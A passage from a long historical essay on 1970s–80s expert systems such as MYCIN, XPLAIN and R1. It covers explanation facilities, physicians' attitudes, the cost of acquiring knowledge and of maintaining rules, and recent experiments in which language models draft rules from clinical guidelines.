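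The order of the rules also greatly affected what a person could learn by watching MYCIN. For each goal, MYCIN tried the relevant rules by number, and the numbers reflected when somebody had entered them. It asked about alcoholism before steroids if the alcoholism rule had the lower number. In one consultation that Clancey prints, MYCIN asks in turn about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcohol, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, a throat infection, an ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. No plan lay behind this sequence, though a student would naturally look for one. The order should have made little difference to MYCIN's conclusions, since it generally ran every relevant rule and combined the results.

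Clancey eventually recovered the overall plan by drawing the tree of goals that the rules implied and listing the goals in the order in which the engine would settle them. This gave nine steps, two of them repeats, running from "Is there an infection?" to which bacteria the treatment should cover. The rules contained all of this information, but extracting it took an analysis of the entire rule set. When the group rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge in a clearer form, as NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules were for. MYCIN had only about 500 rules, and the group belonged to the project that had written them.

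### Why a trace could only repeat the rules

Clancey also prints a consultation in which MYCIN asks a physician whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone unusually vulnerable to infection. The physician responds by typing WHY three times.

The first answer is that knowing whether the patient is a compromised host will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, because a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. The second is that knowing whether the patient is immunosuppressed will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids, because a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them. The third is that a patient with bacterial meningitis who is taking steroids may be infected with *E. coli* or one of two other organisms.

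The physician now has three rules but still lacks the fact that connects them, which is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. The second answer also seems to run backwards, from the state of the patient's defences to the drugs the patient has taken. The trace did not mention that rules like that one let MYCIN infer an answer from what it already had instead of asking the physician.

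When a user asked WHY, MYCIN could only report which rule needed the information it had requested and what that rule concluded. Randall Davis, who developed this facility, pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer any other kind of "why" question, such as why a rule was true or why one question came before another.

The same limit applies to any program that explains itself by translating its code, or a record of its run, into English. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, argued that such methods can describe what a program did but cannot show why doing so was reasonable. Programmers usually worked around this with canned text, which they wrote in advance. Canned text can contain a good reason, but it has no connection to the rule it describes. If somebody later changes the rule but not the text, the program will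 give the old reason for the new behaviour.

Traces were very useful to the developers who built the systems, because a trace showed which rule had produced a wrong answer. Gilbert, reviewing the subject in 1989, thought traces helped with debugging but had limited value for most users.

### Recording the reasons during development

William Swartout tried to fix the cause of this problem, using the Digitalis Therapy Advisor as his test case. This program, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Tufts, adjusted doses of a heart drug. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reports that the advisor already gave very good advice and that the new work concerned its explanations. The advisor's programmers had known the reasons for each step but left them out because the program ran without them.

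Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, had a second program write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. This took several parts:

- A domain model held facts about causes. For example, a high level of calcium in the blood makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely, and so does digitalis.
- A set of domain principles held general methods. One of them was roughly that, if a finding adds to a danger the drug also causes, the advisor should check for that finding and reduce the dose when it is present.
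- An automatic programmer began with the overall goal of giving digitalis safely. It matched principles to facts and split the goal into smaller steps until it had working code.
- XPLAIN saved the whole tree of steps, with the facts and principles behind each one.

If a doctor asks why the advisor asks for the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN finds the step in the tree that led to the question, then the facts and the principle that produced that step. It can then explain that calcium and digitalis promote the same dangerous rhythm, so a patient with high calcium should get less of the drug. Nobody had to write that answer in advance, and because the explanation and the code come from the same source, they are much less likely to become inconsistent.

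Explaining the reasons for advice required more knowledge engineering, because somebody had to supply the causes and general methods as well as the advice. Knowledge was already the most expensive part of an expert system. The explanations were also limited to what the model contained. XPLAIN could report that calcium promotes a dangerous heart rhythm, but it could explain how only if somebody had entered that too.

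NEOMYCIN addressed a different gap, the diagnostic strategy hidden in the medical rules. It moved this strategy into separate meta-rules that mentioned no diseases, such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." NEOMYCIN could therefore explain its strategy as well as its rules. However, it could not explain why the meta-rules were in a particular order, because the program did not contain the reasons. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), the idea of separating kinds of knowledge carried over from NEOMYCIN to the Explainable Expert System, a later project by Johanna Moore and Swartout.

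Probably few of the systems in Gill's survey could justify their rules, since commercial shells of the time commonly offered traces instead. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review that Clancey co-wrote, describes an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, when research on explanation declined along with expert systems. The commercial record therefore provides very little evidence about whether systems that could justify their rules would have lasted longer.

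### What the English names added

Part of a rule's apparent clarity comes from its vocabulary. Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), some years before the commercial boom. He argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what still needs to be proved. "He may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself," McDermott wrote, in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a short web essay, quotes by way of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

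*Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, repeats another of Drew McDermott's examples, in which a program stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. If a programmer renames "state of mind" as G1073, the program works exactly as before, but its statement that happiness is a G1073 looks far less impressive.

The same test works on Rule A of the toy configurator, which adds a controller when an order has a disk drive but no controller. With the names removed, the rule becomes "if a G1 is on the G2 and no G3 is, add a G3." The engine produces the same orders either way, but a reader can no longer tell that the rule is there because a disk drive cannot work without something to run it. That reason was never in the rule, and readers supplied it from their own knowledge when they saw the names.

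Clancey observed that MYCIN's knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A doctor reading a rule about *E. coli* could use years of training to interpret the name, but MYCIN had only the name, its certainty factors and whatever other rules mentioned it. In 1975 Clancey labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

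Names could also change meaning without anyone noticing. MYCIN used "significant" for an organism that deserved treatment. As authors added rules, the word came to cover both evidence of an infection and a laboratory sample free of contamination. The program still gave correct results, but a newcomer who took the word at face value would have misread the rules.

Rules still need meaningful names, because a rule base full of G-numbers would be useless to the doctors who had to check it. McDermott's test shows how much of a reader's understanding comes from the words, and that part of it doesn't help the reader predict what the program will do.

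### What physicians said they wanted

Doctors still said that they wanted explanations. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, published by Teach and Shortliffe in 1981, surveyed 146 physicians, 85 of whom had registered for a Stanford course on computers in medicine. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and local doctors affiliated with the university who had not registered for the course. They were the 41% who replied out of 149 approached by post.

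The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives a selection.

| The system should... | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Improve the cost-efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
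| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation came first among the physicians' demands, and they agreed about it more closely than about any other item. They did not expect the system to be right every time. These two answers are consistent, since a doctor who expects occasional mistakes needs some way to spot them. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their demands were stronger overall, with the average rising from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance had not changed.

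Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. Their survey cannot show this, because it asked people about systems they might one day use. It did not test whether they would reject an accurate program that explained nothing or accept a poor one that explained itself well. Shortliffe was also MYCIN's principal author and had an obvious interest in explanation. He and Teach wrote in a footnote that the results cannot be generalised with certainty to the country's physicians, but in their recommendations they saw no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. MYCIN could explain its advice, which was the feature these doctors wanted most, but it never went into routine use in clinics.

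### Whether explanations changed anyone's mind

More than a decade later, there was still little experimental evidence that explanations made users more willing to accept advice. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested this with 20 practising auditors and a simulated expert system. Mueller and colleagues report that the auditors all had more than six years' experience and that the case was an audit of an imaginary company that made medical products. Each auditor rated how strongly they believed six of the system's conclusions, saw an explanation, and rated them again.

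The explanations came in three types. A trace, like MYCIN's, listed the steps of inference. A justification gave the reasons behind a step, which XPLAIN recorded. A strategy explanation described the overall plan, which NEOMYCIN made explicit.

Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications had the largest effect. This is the best direct evidence that the missing reasons mattered to users, and it closely fits Clancey's analysis. However, the study was a small laboratory experiment, and the experimenters wrote the system's output. By Mueller and colleagues' account, the auditors could also choose which type of explanation to see, so differences between the types may partly reflect differences between the auditors who chose them. The auditors preferred both traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time on them.

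The experiment measured belief, but not whether the auditors became better at telling good conclusions from bad ones, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer does harm. Swinney studied this risk in another 1995 experiment, which gave 41 auditors printed conclusions and explanations from a system that assessed reserves against bad loans. It examined whether a favourable assessment would make them less sceptical than auditors should be.

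Explanations also could affect only the users who looked at them. Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments of the period, most of them on knowledge-based systems. Explanations mattered to people when something in the output looked wrong, when they wanted to learn, or when they lacked a fact they needed to help solve the problem. If getting an explanation took too much effort, they did without it. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, found that even a single keystroke could affect whether someone looked, and MYCIN's users had to stop and type WHY to get an explanation.

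This helps explain how a doctor can sincerely rate explanation as the most important feature in a survey and then seldom ask for one, much as people value a guarantee they rarely use. Gregor and Benbasat did find that well-designed explanations improved performance and learning and gave users a better opinion of the system. They recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way, fitting them to the case, and including a justification.

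The last recommendation draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim rests on data, on a warrant that connects the data to the claim, and on backing that supports the warrant. In an if-then rule, the conditions are the data, the conclusion is the claim, and the rule itself is the warrant. A trace contains no backing, so when a user doubts a rule, the system can only print the rule again.

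These studies don't show whether explanations that improve people's opinion of a system also keep it in use for years, because none of them followed an installed system. Research on newer AI has not settled the question either. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experimental studies and found the link between explanations and practical outcomes still unclear.

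### Were these systems interpretable?

Some people conclude that understanding AI cannot be what keeps it in use, because expert systems were transparent and failed anyway. Others argue that large rule bases were opaque in practice, so their failure is no evidence about interpretability.

The case for calling these systems transparent is stronger than MYCIN's omissions suggest. People had written every rule, anyone with access could look up the rule behind a conclusion, and a patient reader could work out the rest. Clancey found the screening clauses, reconstructed the plan and helped rebuild the system, and he ends his critique by crediting MYCIN's explicit rules with making this kind of examination possible. Mueller and colleagues add that the early systems could produce explanations fairly directly from hand-written rules, while machine-learning systems may struggle to provide even the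 explanations that researchers found inadequate in the early 1980s. If MYCIN does not count as interpretable, few working systems of similar ability will, and it becomes very hard to test whether interpretability affects use.

Clancey's success took months of expert work, and the authors were available to answer questions. A physician with a list of rules and a WHY command could not predict what MYCIN as a whole would do, even though it used backward chaining, which Davis and King considered the easiest method to follow. Interactions among rules were a worse problem in systems with thousands of rules.

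For *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems*, Bottaci (1985) built small systems for finding routes and identifying micro-organisms, in versions with and without rules, and also compared MYCIN with NEOMYCIN. Bottaci found that knowledge written as rules was no easier to extend than knowledge in other forms. Ease of extension depended on how the developers had organised the knowledge, though in practice good organisation helped much less if the notation obscured it. On these results, the fact that a company's system was "rule-based" is weak evidence that anyone there understood it.

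The second view describes MYCIN as a whole better, but it does not refute the first, because users and maintainers need to understand different things. Clancey came to think that whether a program is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the working habits of a particular community. An infection specialist deciding whether to accept one recommendation needs to see the evidence and the rules, and can often supply the missing reasons from memory. MYCIN offered quite a lot to that specialist but much less to a maintainer, who needs to predict how the whole system will behave in order to add a rule without disrupting the others.

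The history is evidence that readable rules and traces on request were not enough for users. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if maintainers had been able to predict how their systems would behave, or if users had been given reasons.

If expert systems fell out of use mainly because they were opaque, small rule bases should have outlived large ones, since a careful owner could hold a few dozen rules in mind. Gill's main findings do not separate systems by size, so they cannot settle the matter. The best-known single case, R1, is evidence against this explanation. It depended heavily on conflict resolution and must have been among the hardest systems to predict, yet Digital's staff kept using it as it grew.

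## The cost of getting knowledge out of experts

Rules had to come from experts, and getting them was slow. People in the field called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, describe it as "well-known and crucial". Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, attributes it to experts who were unavailable, unwilling, or unable to say everything relevant about what they knew and how they reasoned. A company could pay for experts' time, but that did not help them explain things they had never had to put into words.

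### One rule, from interview to test

*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the MYCIN builders' account of the project, describes the first stage of their procedure as the hardest. The expert and the knowledge engineer had to agree on which concepts mattered and how they were related. But the engineer knew little about the subject, and the words an expert uses with a novice are often too loose for solving hard problems. Once they had agreed, they could write rules fairly quickly.

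The chapter shows an engineer entering a rule in 1974. The engineer types NR, for "new rule", and the program assigns the rule the number 200. The engineer types four conditions in near-English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), it came from the blood, and it probably entered the body through the gut. The conclusion is that the organism is probably a *Bacteroides*. MYCIN prompts for the certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the engineer types 9.

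MYCIN translated these lines into LISP, then back into English, and printed the result for approval. The printed rule had five conditions, because "gram-negative rod" contains two facts, the stain and the shape, and it showed the 9 as 0.9. When the engineer typed YES, MYCIN added the rule to the knowledge base.

Testing the rule took longer than typing it. The engineer first reran old cases from the group's library, many of them overnight, to see whether the new rule had changed any of MYCIN's advice. Suppose MYCIN now suggested *Bacteroides* for an old patient in whom the specialist had identified something else. The engineer would take the case back to the expert, who might lower the 9 or remember a condition that had seemed too obvious to mention. The engineer would then change the rule and run the old cases again. Once they all came out right, the expert would try new cases until one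 went wrong, and the process would start over. It ended when a substantial number of new cases revealed no problems.

The group considered this slow loop a key problem in building an expert system. But especially in the early years, they also spent much of their time on other work. They had to keep changing the program because experts suggested kinds of knowledge it could not handle, and they had to learn how the experts saw diagnosis and treatment as a whole.

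The system's designers had hoped that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the others or learning how the engine worked. In practice, some experts wanted to see similar rules before they chose a certainty factor, because it is easier to compare the strength of two pieces of evidence than to give either a number. Experts also sometimes had to know how the engine would use a rule before they could predict its effect.

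### What R1's knowledge cost

McDermott reported that the first version of R1, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and took about three person-months to build. Judging by its mistakes on harder orders, he guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, so handling special situations had taken about twice as many rules as the basic task.

Each of R1's 420 component descriptions also needed eight to ten facts. Digital had no single source for these facts, and many were not machine-readable. Collecting them took about another three person-months.

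Six specialists then checked R1's output for 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others, or about 58 hours in all. If all six worked throughout, the check took nearly 350 hours of expert time. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. McDermott estimated that getting R1 to this point took a little under one person-year.

That was little work for a program that could begin to replace human configurers, but McDermott was lucky in his task. An engineer at Digital had already divided it into subtasks, and two manuals contained much of the detail. The project had also nearly started with the PDP-11, an older line of computers with over ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that if it had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

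R1 also needed more rules after the first 750. Between May and December 1980, factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders, although many people at Digital had expected R1 to configure at least 90% correctly soon after the test. R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and adding the knowledge that the reports showed was missing took about another 100 rules.

Knowledge acquisition could go smoothly when the task was narrow and one expert could judge the results. Gaines quotes an account of a system that monitored fermentation at a plant owned by the drug company Eli Lilly. Within a few weeks, the plant's expert was satisfied that the system reached the same conclusions he would have from the same data. It then took over that part of his job, which freed 40 hours of his time a month. The company had captured his judgement before he took early retirement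 in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced staff.

### Why experts could not dictate their rules

Experts were often wrong about how much they had explained. For two of R1's subtasks, Digital's specialists swore they had told McDermott everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as fixed LISP procedures. But they had left things out, and the next version of R1 replaced the procedures with about 25 rules. McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply some of their knowledge only when they saw a program make a mistake because it lacked that knowledge.

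Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, base their explanation on GARVAN-ES1, a system for interpreting thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. It added clinical comments to laboratory reports for general practitioners, and was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use. After studying the problems of maintaining it, they concluded that experts "never report on how they reach a decision", but instead justify why the decision is correct. The justification varies with the situation in which they are asked for it. It is accurate and adequate in that situation, but causes problems when a knowledge engineer turns it into a rule that applies everywhere.

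In an example from Richards, "it croaks" is a good reason for calling an animal a frog if the only alternative is a leopard. But "if it croaks, it is a frog" fails as a general rule once someone brings up a toad. Asked how the two differ, the same person might point out the toad's short back legs. The person already knew this but had no reason to mention it when the choice was between a frog and a leopard.

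An engineer who asks for general rules therefore gets answers that fit whatever cases the expert has in mind at the time. Showing specialists R1's mistakes worked better than asking them for everything they knew because each mistake gave them a new situation to consider. The way experts' answers depend on the case at hand also led Compton and Jansen to ripple-down rules, which tie each correction to the case that prompted it.

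Compton and Jansen's claim that experts never report how they reach a conclusion is probably too strong. They based it on one system, and an expert who follows a written procedure, such as a building code, can report the steps fairly well. But companies mostly wanted expert systems for judgement that nobody had written down.

### What the interviewers left out

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, did extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she found that they used the word "work" very selectively and left out whole parts of their own work when they described it. They studied experts just as selectively, so their knowledge bases represented only part of what the experts did. The builders spoke of systems that "fall off the knowledge cliff" in situations outside their knowledge, and saw this as a purely technical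 problem. Forsythe thought the builders' own unspoken assumptions were also to blame.

Compton and Jansen attributed the problem to the answers that experts give, while Forsythe attributed it partly to how engineers asked their questions. If Forsythe was right, it would have helped to watch experts at work for longer and ask about more of what they did. Fieldwork can show that engineers missed things, but not how many failures this caused.

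In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, Roy objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers, and he puts much of the blame on the restrictive notations they had to use. MYCIN's screening clauses partly support Roy, because the rule language had no way to mark them as such.

### Software that interviewed the expert

If interviewing was the bottleneck, a program might do some of it. Randall Davis's TEIRESIAS, written for MYCIN, let an expert correct the rules while reviewing a case that MYCIN had got wrong. It compared each new rule with existing rules of the same kind and suggested what might be missing. The MYCIN group considered the experiment highly successful, and much of the program went into the shell EMYCIN. However, the project's infectious-disease specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS.

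*Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models* (Birmingham and Klinker, 1993) reviews later tools, including ETS and KSSO, which used the repertory grid, a technique from psychology. The expert lists items, such as diseases, names features that distinguish them, and rates each item on each feature. The program looks for clusters in the ratings and asks the expert about them. This helped establish the basic terms of a field. Even so, *Beyond the Repertory Grid* criticizes designers of acquisition tools for giving little attention to the early conceptual work, the stage MYCIN's builders had found hardest.

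Other tools assumed one method of solving problems and collected only the knowledge that method needed. SALT was for design tasks in which a program proposes a value, checks it against the constraints and revises it if necessary. In one example, an elevator expert fills in a form about doors that open from the centre, specifying that the gap on each side of the doorway should be half the difference between the width of the platform and the width of the opening. The form also has a field for the reason, where the expert writes that such doors look best when centred. SALT automatically turns the form into a rule, but the printed rule leaves out the reason, which is the kind of reason MYCIN's rules also lacked.

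These tools could save a great deal of time:

| Tool | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPAL | Cancer-treatment plans | Cut the time to encode one plan from about six weeks to one |
| BURN | Estimating the computer equipment a customer needs | Five prototypes; full-scale ones took 4 to 17 days |
| SALT | Configuring elevators | An elevator expert built the first version, and experts went on to maintain it |
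| CGEN | Designing computers | Acquired over 5,000 rules; about a dozen sites installed it |

Knowledge engineers used OPAL to encode 36 treatment plans within 12 months in 1986. Without it, at six weeks per plan, the same work would have taken one person about four years.

However, somebody had to analyse the whole type of task and build the tool before the savings could begin. Birmingham and Klinker thought the tools were at least as complex as the expert systems they produced, and few people had the skill to build them. It was also hard to tell in advance whether a tool would suit a new task, and a tool built around the wrong method was useless. OPAL was worth building because cancer specialists needed many plans of the same kind, but a company that wanted one expert system for an unusual job had much less to gain.

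### Rules induced from examples

Donald Michie, an AI pioneer at the University of Edinburgh, argued that experts are better at supplying examples than at stating rules. In the late 1970s the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, a program that derived rules from examples with known answers. He developed it using chess endgames.

ID3 repeatedly splits the examples into groups, each time on the feature that reduces average entropy the most. Entropy measures how mixed the answers in a group are: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of examples with answer i. It is 0 when all the answers are the same, and 1 when they are split evenly between two answers.

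Suppose four of eight machines are faulty, so the entropy is 1. All four faulty machines run hot and none of the others do, so splitting on temperature reduces the entropy to 0. Two faulty machines and two sound ones were built on a Monday, so splitting on whether a machine was built on a Monday leaves the entropy at 1. ID3 therefore chooses temperature and produces the rule that a machine is faulty if it runs hot.

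The usual industrial example of rule induction is GASOIL, which the oil company BP built in the mid-1980s to help design equipment for separating gas from oil. Advocates of induction say it had about 2,800 rules and took one person-year to develop, while XCON, the later name for R1, had 8,000 rules and took 180 person-years. By these figures, induction produced rules about 60 times as fast. The comparison is unfair to XCON, whose total must include years of extensions. R1's first 750 rules took under a person-year, and GASOIL was less than four times as fast as that. Even this comparison is rough, because rules in different systems vary a lot in size.

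Induction shifted much of the remaining work to preparing examples. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a project with good records could perhaps skip the early conceptual work, but only if the terms in the records were good enough for solving the problem. If the cases had no reliable answers, experts had to classify them by hand, and Richards notes that tired people do this inconsistently. The resulting rules were also not always readable. Quinlan's chess program gave correct answers, but chess players could make little sense of its decision trees, and Michie considered this a serious defect.

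### Cyc

Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the early 1980s, was the largest attempt to write knowledge down by hand. Lenat wanted to give a program the everyday knowledge that narrow expert systems lacked. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected that Cyc would then have enough knowledge to learn the rest from books and newspapers.

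The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium of American companies, funded Cyc. Haigh gives the resources as 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures may describe the whole consortium, which had other projects, so they are better treated as an upper limit on what Cyc received from it. In 1994, as MCC began to fall apart, the project moved to a private company, which continued to develop and license Cyc. Cyc grew to 30 million rules.

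Cyc did not become the general learner that Lenat had planned. Haigh suggests that this was at least partly because nobody could build a single consistent knowledge base on Cyc's scale. More interviews could not solve this problem, because statements that are correct in their original context may conflict when combined, much as croaking no longer identifies a frog once toads are included.

### Whether readable rules made this cheaper

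Readability did help with knowledge acquisition. When MYCIN printed Rule 200 back in English, the engineer could see at once whether the program had interpreted the rule correctly. The MYCIN group wanted the system to be understandable partly because it improved through criticism, often from people who did not know how the program worked. The group reported that separating medical knowledge from the rest of the program made acquisition simpler, but "not to the extent we had hoped".

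The frog rule shows one reason the benefit was limited. An expert who read it would probably approve it, because it repeats what the expert said. Reading a rule is a good way to check whether the engineer wrote it down correctly, but the expert has to see the program fail to discover cases that neither of them has thought of.

R1's specialists mainly checked its output. They could have done the same with a program they could not read, as long as someone else could find and fix the cause of each mistake. Readability therefore mattered a great deal to McDermott but much less to the specialists whose knowledge he was collecting.

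### Language models as rule writers

Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, can now draft rules without a knowledge engineer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that they can overcome the acquisition bottleneck by translating scientific literature into formal statements, provided that the results are then checked using other software and links to the original evidence.

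In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues tested this on British guidelines for diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer. They used Claude Opus 4.5, then the most capable model for the purpose. The model listed the medical terms in a guideline, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. Under one rule, a patient with obstructive jaundice is offered a particular scan. Three clinicians compared the rules with the original text, using a near-English version of each rule to help them.

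Most of the pancreatic cancer rules were correct, but only about 55% of the lung cancer rules were. The examples in the model's instructions all came from the pancreatic guideline, which probably made the lung guideline harder. When the model was asked for the lung rules in a single step, 58% were correct, which was not a significant difference.

The model's most common mistake was leaving something out, such as the word "urgent". It also had trouble with the order of procedures. When the guideline recommended a scan before draining the bile duct, the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) extracts condition-action rules from instructional documents, with separate stages to handle missed instructions, rules that combine several duties, and rules that conflict or have no basis in the text.

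Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 invented patients. About 89% of the recommendations the system made were right, and it made about 77% of the recommendations it should have. Most errors arose when the model turned the patient's description into facts the rules could use. The 20 patients activated only about 64% of the rules, so this test did not cover the rest.

These results are good enough for a first draft but not for unsupervised use. Readable rules are particularly valuable here because a clinician can compare a rule with the guideline and notice that the word "urgent" is missing. If an expert has never written the knowledge down, there is no text to compare the rule with.

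*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) uses a language model's own knowledge instead of a document as the source of rules. The method prompts the model and turns its answers into logical rules, which an expert then validates. The resulting systems ran without errors, but a program can do that even when its rules are false, so the expert's check matters even more.

Interviews remain difficult. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), a model's interview questions were broadly comparable to human ones, but a question about potential partners for a project missed a crucial point an expert would naturally have included. Even a better interviewer might not get the knowledge it needs. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model predicted how 46 people would answer 25 dilemmas. It was right 40.0% of the time with their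 full interviews and 39.2% with no information about them. The dilemmas were not professional decisions, but the result fits Compton and Jansen's view that what people say about themselves is a poor guide to how they decide.

Records of experts at work seem more promising. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, studied how mathematics tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave the model GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations, including the experts' replies, and asked it to write its own guide. They then gave different guides to people who had never tutored mathematics and compared these novices' replies with the experts' on a ten-point scale.

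| Guidance given to novices | How far they scored below experts |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 |
| The guide from expert interviews | 0.43 |
| A guide GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| A guide GPT-4o wrote from the conversations | −0.09 (slightly above) |

The guide based on conversations scored significantly better than the one based on interviews. Without the conversations, GPT-4o's guide was about as good as the experts' own, so the improvement came from seeing what experts did. But GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the replies were rated clearly more caring but not significantly more useful. The guides were also advice for people, which is much easier to write than rules a program must follow exactly.

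Language models now do much of the drafting that knowledge engineers did, at least where a document or a good record of experts' decisions already exists. Somebody who knows the subject still has to check the rules and try them on cases. Gupta and colleagues left a comparison with manual work for future research, so it is not yet clear how much time and effort the models save.

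## The cost of keeping thousands of rules correct

An expert system's rules need changes for as long as anyone uses it, because users find mistakes and because products, laws and treatments change. The toy configurator shows how a sensible edit to one rule can change what another rule does.

Rule B has three conditions and puts a disk controller in a free slot. Rule C has two conditions and puts a tape interface in a free slot. If both are eligible, the engine fires the one with more conditions. Suppose an order includes a disk drive, a controller, a tape drive and a tape interface, and cabinet 1 has one free slot. Rule B fires, and the controller gets the slot.

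A maintainer then notices that Rule C also installs tape interfaces that customers bought as spares, and adds two conditions to stop this:

- Rule C (revised): IF an unplaced tape interface is on the order, AND cabinet 1 has a free slot, AND a tape drive is on the order, AND that tape drive has no interface yet, THEN put the tape interface in that slot.

| | Conditions in Rule B | Conditions in Rule C | Rule that fires | Board left out |
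| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | 3 | 2 | B | Tape interface |
| After the edit | 3 | 4 | C | Controller |

The slot holds only one board, so one device has to go without, and the edit changed which one. Rule C now applies to fewer orders, as the maintainer intended, but when it does apply, it now runs before Rule B. The maintainer didn't change Rule B, and all the rules are as easy to read as before. To foresee the problem, the maintainer would have had to remember how the engine chooses between rules and then find every other rule that uses a slot, which takes a minute when there are three rules.

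R1's special case strategy would not have ranked Rule C above Rule B, because Rule C does not match everything that Rule B does. But it had a similar weakness. McDermott printed four of R1's nine rules for assigning power supplies. One installs a power supply for a module "of any type". Another installs both a power supply and the particular regulator needed by a module called a unibus adaptor. When both rules are eligible, the engine chooses the adaptor rule, because it matches everything the general rule does and the regulator as well.

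If a maintainer adds a condition about some other component to the general rule, neither rule will match every case the other does, so the rule for the adaptor loses its guaranteed priority. The engine might then install the power supply without the regulator, even though nobody edited the rule that deals with regulators.

### Why extending R1 looked easy in 1980

In his April 1980 report, McDermott described refining and extending such a system as "quite easy". He had good reason to think so, because R1's knowledge of configuration had just almost tripled in about four months.

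When an expert objected to something R1 had done, McDermott usually split the rule responsible by copying it and adding a condition to the copy. Under the special case strategy, R1 then used the copy whenever the new condition held and the original otherwise. More often than not, R1 lacked the information needed to tell the two cases apart, so McDermott also had to write rules to fetch it. Changes rarely had bad side effects, and those that did occur usually stayed within one subtask.

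The subtasks limited the damage because each rule's conditions named its subtask, and only rules for the current subtask could fire. Leaving aside the rules that printed the results, R1 had 666 rules in 84 subtasks, or about eight each. Eight rules form 28 pairs, so if R1's rules were evenly spread, about 2,350 of the roughly 221,000 possible pairs could compete directly to fire next. McDermott had also written the rules himself, for a single model of computer.

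The same report suggests that R1 as a whole was already hard to predict. McDermott tried to work out how many different rules could fire immediately after any given rule. He called finding the exact average "more or less impossible", since it would mean tracing the effects of every possible order, so he estimated it from 20 sample orders. On average, about two different rules followed each rule, and about half the rules were always followed by the same rule.

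Those 20 orders also show how hard it was to test a change. About a third of the rules fired on every order, and about another third never fired. If a maintainer changed one of the unused rules and reran the 20 orders, the output would probably be identical whether the change was right or wrong. McDermott expected 200 orders to leave very few rules unused, but many would still fire only occasionally. These were the exceptions, which experts had found hardest to remember.

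R1's rules were also less readable than MYCIN's. McDermott wrote them in OPS4, a programming language from Carnegie-Mellon, and the English versions in his report are his own free translations. He admitted that an OPS4 rule "looks only remotely like its English equivalent". Anyone who did not know the language needed a person to translate, so Digital's specialists could judge R1's output but could not check its rules without help.

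### From 772 rules to 6,200

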